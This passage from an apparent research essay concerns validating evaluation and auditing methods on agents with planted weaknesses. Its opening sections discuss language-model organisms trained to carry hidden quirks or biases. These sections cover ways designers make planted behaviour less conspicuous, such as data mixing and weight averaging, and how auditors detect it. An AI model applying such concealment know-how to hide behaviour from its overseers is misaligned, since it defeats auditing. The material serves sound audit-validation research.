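They advise designers to train on pairs of better and worse answers, which preserved more medical accuracy than training on example answers alone. They advise against mixing ordinary chat data into the training, though this is a common way to make a planted behaviour less conspicuous. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made the model's reasoning easier to tell from the original model's, because the model picked up stylistic habits from the added chats. Szablewski and colleagues had also found mixing unreliable. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in four.

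Wang and colleagues' third recommendation is to undo part of the training by averaging the altered network with the original. In one model with an age bias, keeping 80% of the change left the bias about as frequent and brought the model's other abilities closer to the original's. Keeping 60% or less made the bias too rare to count as planted. Designers can use averaging to trade the strength of a behaviour against its side effects, but they have to measure the result each time. Wang and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment both mention the danger that designers could end up with models that do well on these five measures but are still unrealistic in some way the measures don't capture.

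### How far the designer knows the answer

Model organisms can test parts of an audit that simulated agents can't, because simulated agents produce only scores, while an auditor can question a language model and look inside it. Conversation alone can reveal a lot. Among the medical models, audits that relied on conversation were more successful when the model's written reasoning mentioned its bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. The tests of tools for looking inside a model are less complete. The best results in *The Model Organism Lottery* generally came from comparing the altered model with the original, and auditors of a real model often have no clean version to compare it with.

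The ground truth for a model organism is less certain than the rule that defines a simulated agent. The designer knows what they tried to add, but the original model may already have had quirks, and the training may have created more. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates their scoring, since an investigator may report a genuine problem that isn't on the list of planted behaviours.

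One remedy is to check every unexpected finding on both the original model and a control that went through the same training without the planted behaviour. If the finding appears in all three models, it was there from the start. If it appears in the organism and the control but not in the original, the training caused it. In either case, the designer should add it to the ground truth instead of counting it as a false alarm. One of Treutlein and colleagues' two benign models was a partial control of this kind, because it had been trained further on harmless documents. Both benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released model, so the auditor couldn't rule out sabotage in either.

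The ground truth for simulated agents can also contain errors, but a table of pass rates is enough to reveal those errors. Language models are harder to check because no list of prompts covers everything they might do.

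## What the results say about learned policies

A developer who has trained an agent wants to know whether an evaluation method has assessed it correctly. A result with synthetic agents can support that assessment, but how strongly depends partly on how hard the planted case was to evaluate.

Agent 6, which fails on lava, is an easy case. Anyone who compared its pass rates with and without lava would find the weakness, so even a poor method will usually succeed. Agent 16, the noisy fraudster, is a hard one. Suppose a "good" method is one that would give correct verdicts on trained agents, and that good and poor methods find the two weaknesses at these invented rates:

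| Planted case | Good method finds it | Poor method finds it | Evidence if found | Evidence if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 6 (lava) | 98% | 80% | 1.2 to 1 for the method | 10 to 1 against |
| Agent 16 (shortcut) | 60% | 5% | 12 to 1 for the method | 2.4 to 1 against |

A method that finds an easy planted weakness has shown almost nothing in its favour, although missing one is strong evidence against it. Most of the weaknesses that Team B named correctly were severe and involved a single feature that its model included, so they resemble the first row.

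Inferring that evaluators who fail on synthetic agents would also fail on trained ones assumes that trained agents are no easier to diagnose. That is usually reasonable, since a simulated agent has fixed probabilities, recorded features and no side effects. But evaluators can watch a trained agent move, and they might have seen a trained version of agent 15 walk into lava. Team B's mistake about agent 15 is therefore stronger evidence against diagnosing agents from scores alone than against diagnosing them from scores and trajectories.

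There are several objections to extending a success with synthetic agents to learned policies.

### Weaknesses nobody thought to plant

Designers can plant only the weaknesses they can imagine. Team A chose weaknesses that have names, such as lava, memory and a bias to one side, but a trained network may fail in a way that nobody has named. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* describes recurrent networks that learned to forage in a virtual arena and developed structured exploration, a memory for food patches that combined several factors, and a form of planning. The researchers could recover these strategies only with analysis tools inspired by neuroscience. A designer working from a description of the task would probably not have planted them.

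One remedy is to copy a trained agent's profile by measuring its pass rate for each combination of features and using those rates as the rule for a synthetic agent. The designer doesn't have to know why the original fails, because the copy's rule is known exactly. The copy still misses any cause of failure that depends on unrecorded features.

### Errors that cluster

A real policy's failures tend to cluster, while a simulated agent's results are independent draws. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for how much information such clustering removes:

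design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of similar instances in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the 359 cup tests come in groups of 20 near-identical layouts, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is then 10.5, so the tests give about as much information as 34 independent ones. An evaluator who treats them as independent will report a margin of error less than a third as wide as it should be.

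The objection is correct about the 30 agents, but designers can easily address it by having the program draw one random number for each group of similar instances. Each instance then uses its group's number with a probability of 0.71 and a fresh number otherwise. Two instances in a group share a number about half the time, which gives their results a correlation of about 0.5 if they have the same chance of passing. Designers can then check whether the method's uncertainty estimates are still accurate.

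### Agents that never learned anything

The 30 agents' profiles did not come from training. This matters less than it seems for a method that uses only scores, because it can't distinguish a network's scores from a random-number generator's. Learning can affect its result only through the pattern of passes and failures. The lack of training is a much stronger objection to methods that examine an agent's internals, since the audits of language models depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into them.

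Whether the results about scores carry over to learned policies depends on whether trained agents fail in patterns like the ones designers plant. Software engineers have likewise long debated whether seeded faults resemble real ones.

### Whether seeded faults resemble real ones

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites earlier research that found a correlation between how well tests detect seeded faults (mutants) and how well they detect real ones. This supports using seeded faults to compare sets of tests, but it doesn't mean that the detection rates carry over to real faults, because the best set could catch 95% of the seeded faults and only half of the real ones. By the same reasoning, the 30 agents are evidence that the measurement layout forecasts more accurately than an overall average, but weaker evidence that it describes 75% of agents correctly.

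Sion and April's own study, from October 2026, concerns software written by AI agents. A coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services from specifications, five times each, along with tests for them. A second copy of the model, which hadn't seen the first one's conversation, wrote more tests from the specification and then from the code. The researchers ran both sets of tests on 46 faulty versions of the services, each made by one small edit. The first agent's tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average, and the second copy's caught 95.4%.

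The researchers couldn't compare the seeded faults with natural ones, because all 15 programs passed the hidden tests. Sion and April acknowledge that the seeded faults may not represent the faults of agent-written code. As coding agents improve, testers will depend more on seeded faults and have fewer real ones to compare them with. Evaluators of reinforcement-learning agents, by contrast, have plenty of natural failures but don't know their causes.

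The study also shows that the result of a comparison may depend on only a few planted cases. The two sets of tests did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults, and the second copy's tests did better on 11 of the other 12. Those 11 involved subtle interactions, such as a fault that tied the key preventing duplicate payments to a login session instead of to the user. The builder had programmed this correctly every time but never tested it.

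### Shared assumptions

Team A and Team B didn't think of all the same causes of failure, since 17 of the 30 profiles used features that Team B's model lacked. But both teams could have overlooked the same cause, and then no planted agent would have revealed it.

Sion and April wrote the faults for one service themselves and had language models from two other developers write the specifications, hidden tests and faults for the other two. On those two services alone, seven faults favoured the second copy's tests and none favoured the builder's, so the result didn't depend on faults that the researchers had chosen.

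Using outsiders doesn't guarantee different assumptions, however. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently developed programs still failed in correlated ways. In their own study, tests written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 85.1% of the faults, no more than the builder's own tests. They compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have had a different perspective but been worse at writing tests.

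### Trained agents on the object-permanence tasks

The 2024 study by Voudouris and colleagues shows what learned failures look like on these tasks. The researchers trained ten agents, one with PPO and one with Dreamer-v3 on each of five training programmes, for 2 million to 10 million steps. They tested each agent on 4,202 tasks, of which 1,830 required object permanence. The 30 children played up to 51 of these tasks.

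An agent's results counted as robust evidence of object permanence only if they beat those of the five kinds of random agent and the hand-written agent without object memory. The children served as a probable positive case, because psychologists expect object permanence to be well established by age four.

The children passed 74% of the tasks they played. Their scores rose from 68% at age four to 86% at age seven, though only three children were that old. The hand-written agent passed 43%, the best trained agent 20% and the random agents 9%. Four of the ten trained agents did worse than the random ones. Voudouris and colleagues concluded that only the children showed evidence of robust object permanence.

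The Dreamer-v3 results show why the verdict on a trained agent takes more than a comparison of tests with controls:

| What Dreamer-v3 trained on | Steps | Basic tasks passed | Grid: control | Grid: hidden | Chick: control | Chick: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tasks | 2 million | 80% | 44% | 4% | 13% | 7% |
| Basic tasks, 300 controls | 4 million | 9% | 43% | 3% | 20% | 5% |
| Basic tasks, all controls | 8 million | 18% | 70% | 6% | 41% | 21% |
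| Basic tasks, 300 controls, 300 tests | 6 million | 11% | 21% | 6% | 27% | 25% |
| Basic tasks, all controls, 300 tests | 10 million | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random agents, for comparison | – | 34% | 9% | 3% | 7% | 3% |

The agent in the fourth row did almost as well on the chick tests as on their controls. That small gap is not enough for an evaluator to credit the agent with object permanence, because the agent had trained on some of the tests and passed only 11% of the basic tasks. The hand-written agent also passed 49% of the same chick tests without any memory for objects.

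Two of the agents passed 6% of the grid tests, slightly more than the hand-written agent's 4%. The researchers found these two agents marginally better than the random ones, but did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. An agent that reached one hole at random would pass about 8% of the tests even if every grid had 12 holes, so the two agents' scores are not evidence that they remembered where the reward fell.

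These results also support the objection that designers plant only the weaknesses they can imagine. Four of the five Dreamer-v3 agents did worse on the basic tasks than random movement. The agent in the third row passed 70% of the grid controls but only 18% of the basic tasks, perhaps because later training overwrote what it had learned earlier. None of Team A's 30 profiles shows this pattern. Even the context-specific agents, which fail whole task families, pass the basic tasks as often as any others.

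The measurement layout would fit such an agent poorly, because it never gives an instance that is easier on every demand a lower chance of passing than a harder one. It would have to treat many of the agent's failures on basic tasks as noise. A designer could test the method on this case by copying the agent's pass rates into a synthetic profile.

The overall scores also differ. Of the 30 synthetic agents, 28 pass at least 38% of their instances, while no trained agent in the 2024 study passed more than 20%. The two studies used different selections of tasks, but the gap is large. Team B's results therefore provide little evidence about agents as weak as those in the 2024 study. They may be more informative about well-trained agents, such as the leading entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics.

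### Profiles of the Olympics entrants

The 68 entrants that Burden and colleagues profiled passed between 4% and 99% of the 69 simple tasks. The ability estimates add little to very high or very low scores, because an agent that passes nearly every task has both abilities near the maximum and one that fails nearly every task has both near zero. The profiles could be most useful for agents with middling scores, where two agents with the same score may need different repairs.

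Two entrants called Cocel and Sparklemotion each passed 36% of the tasks:

| Entrant | Navigation (maximum 5.3) | Vision (maximum 1.9) | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocel | 0.25 ± 0.24 | 1.07 ± 0.51 | 0.26 ± 0.13 |
| Sparklemotion | 0.40 ± 0.38 | 0.59 ± 0.45 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |

Cocel appears to have better vision than Sparklemotion, but the difference of 0.48 is smaller than its standard deviation of about 0.68. This is very weak evidence that a developer should work on Sparklemotion's vision.

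Eleven other entrants passed 26% of the tasks and received almost identical profiles, including a slight bias to the right. Several teams may have submitted nearly the same agent. If so, the similar profiles suggest that the method is consistent, but not that it is accurate. The 68 entrants would also provide fewer than 68 separate tests of the method.

Team B's successes don't validate these profiles, because Team B had 2,188 instances for each agent instead of 69, and used different tasks. A closer check would simulate entrants with known navigation and vision abilities on the same 69 tasks. One simulated entrant could have Cocel's estimated abilities and another Sparklemotion's. Repeating the simulation many times would show how often the method correctly identifies the one with better vision.

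The figures for the entrants and the 30 synthetic agents come from the September 2023 version of the study. Burden and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025, and it now covers recovering the profiles of hand-crafted agents and estimating those of agents trained with deep reinforcement learning. Only the hand-crafted agents have known profiles, so confidence in the estimates for the trained agents still depends on how closely the two groups resemble each other.

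### Language models in the arena

Language models can also control an agent in Animal-AI, but how they do so makes their failures harder to interpret. *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40 tasks, four from each of the ten levels of the Olympics. Each model tried every task three times. The paper compared their results with those of the competition's ten best entrants and 59 children aged six to ten.

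The models passed some tasks on the two easiest levels but only an occasional task on the harder levels, including the one on object permanence and working memory. The children did better than the models on every level, and no model beat the ten entrants as a group on any level. Adding a worked example to the prompt made no notable difference overall in a test on the first three levels.

These failures don't show that the models lacked object permanence. The models moved by writing short scripts, such as an instruction to turn 180 degrees, and received one image after each script ended. If a reward dropped behind a barrier during a turn, the model would never have seen it fall. Mecattaf and colleagues also saw models nearly line up with a reward, walk past it and use more moves to turn back. Each model could write at most 30 scripts per episode, while children and trained agents could act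 at every time step.

All three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's. Bugaud (2026) tested language models on rodent tasks presented as text. Open-weight models scored well below approximate reference values for rodents, while the leading proprietary models reached them. But one model's score ranged from 20% to 57% depending only on the interface settings. Bugaud therefore treats the results as describing the model and interface together.

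A measurement layout with no term for the interface would probably attribute such failures to navigation or memory. Evaluators could measure the interface's effect with a scripted agent that is given the reward's location. If the agent passes nearly every task when it acts at each time step but only 60% when limited to 30 scripts, the interface accounts for the difference. The scripted agent has no weakness in memory or object permanence, so any such weakness the method reports is a false positive.

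### Predicting choices from training history

Researchers can control and record what an ordinary agent trains on, even though they don't plant a specific weakness in it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used agents' training to predict the behaviour of their learned policies. They trained 298 agents to find objects in small mazes. Some agents learned to seek one object, such as a red cross, and others learned to seek one object and then another. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps. In 190 of the training programmes, the mazes also contained an object that gave no reward.

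The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained to seek. They gave each object a score for each agent, so that:

p(chooses A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's choices correctly predicted which object it would favour in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Because the scores came from each agent's own choices, this result doesn't show that anyone could predict those preferences from the agents' training.

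To predict preferences from training alone, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It gives every colour and shape a value and adds the two to get an object's value. Simulated training on an object raises its value towards a target. For example, suppose that the target is 4, all values start at zero, and colour and shape learn equally fast:

| Simulated training | Red | Cross | Ring |
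|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, the red ring is already worth 2 when its training begins, because the agent values red. It needs only 2 more points, one each for red and ring. The cross keeps its value, red becomes stronger, and the ring gains less than it would have without the earlier training. Brown and Young observed all three effects in their trained agents.

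If the agent in the second row then meets a black cross (value 2) and a black ring (value 1), it should choose the cross in about 73% of the episodes in which it reaches either object. The agent in the third row, which trained on the same objects in the opposite order, should choose the cross in only 27%.

The full model lets some features count more than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. Shape generally influenced the real agents more than colour did. The model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. When the researchers fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two, and it did better than every alternative they tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation.

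The researchers used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, and they trained each agent from a single random starting point. Rabinowitz and colleagues' memoryless agents shared a design but followed walls on different sides, so some of the maze agents' preferences may likewise be accidents of a single run. The large number of training programmes partly makes up for this when the researchers look for general patterns, but not when they explain one agent's behaviour.

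Designers of synthetic agents could use the model to generate preferences that resemble learned ones. They could simulate training on a sequence of goals, use the resulting values to generate choices, and test whether an evaluator can recover those values from the choices. The designers would know the values exactly, and the values would come from a model that had predicted the behaviour of real trained agents.

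The model covers what an agent seeks, but not whether it has the skill to get there. In the mazes, a preference from the first stage usually persisted through the second, but in Animal-AI, the Dreamer-v3 agents with further training were much worse at the basic tasks. To predict failures on object-permanence tasks, researchers would also need a model of how agents gain and lose skills during training.
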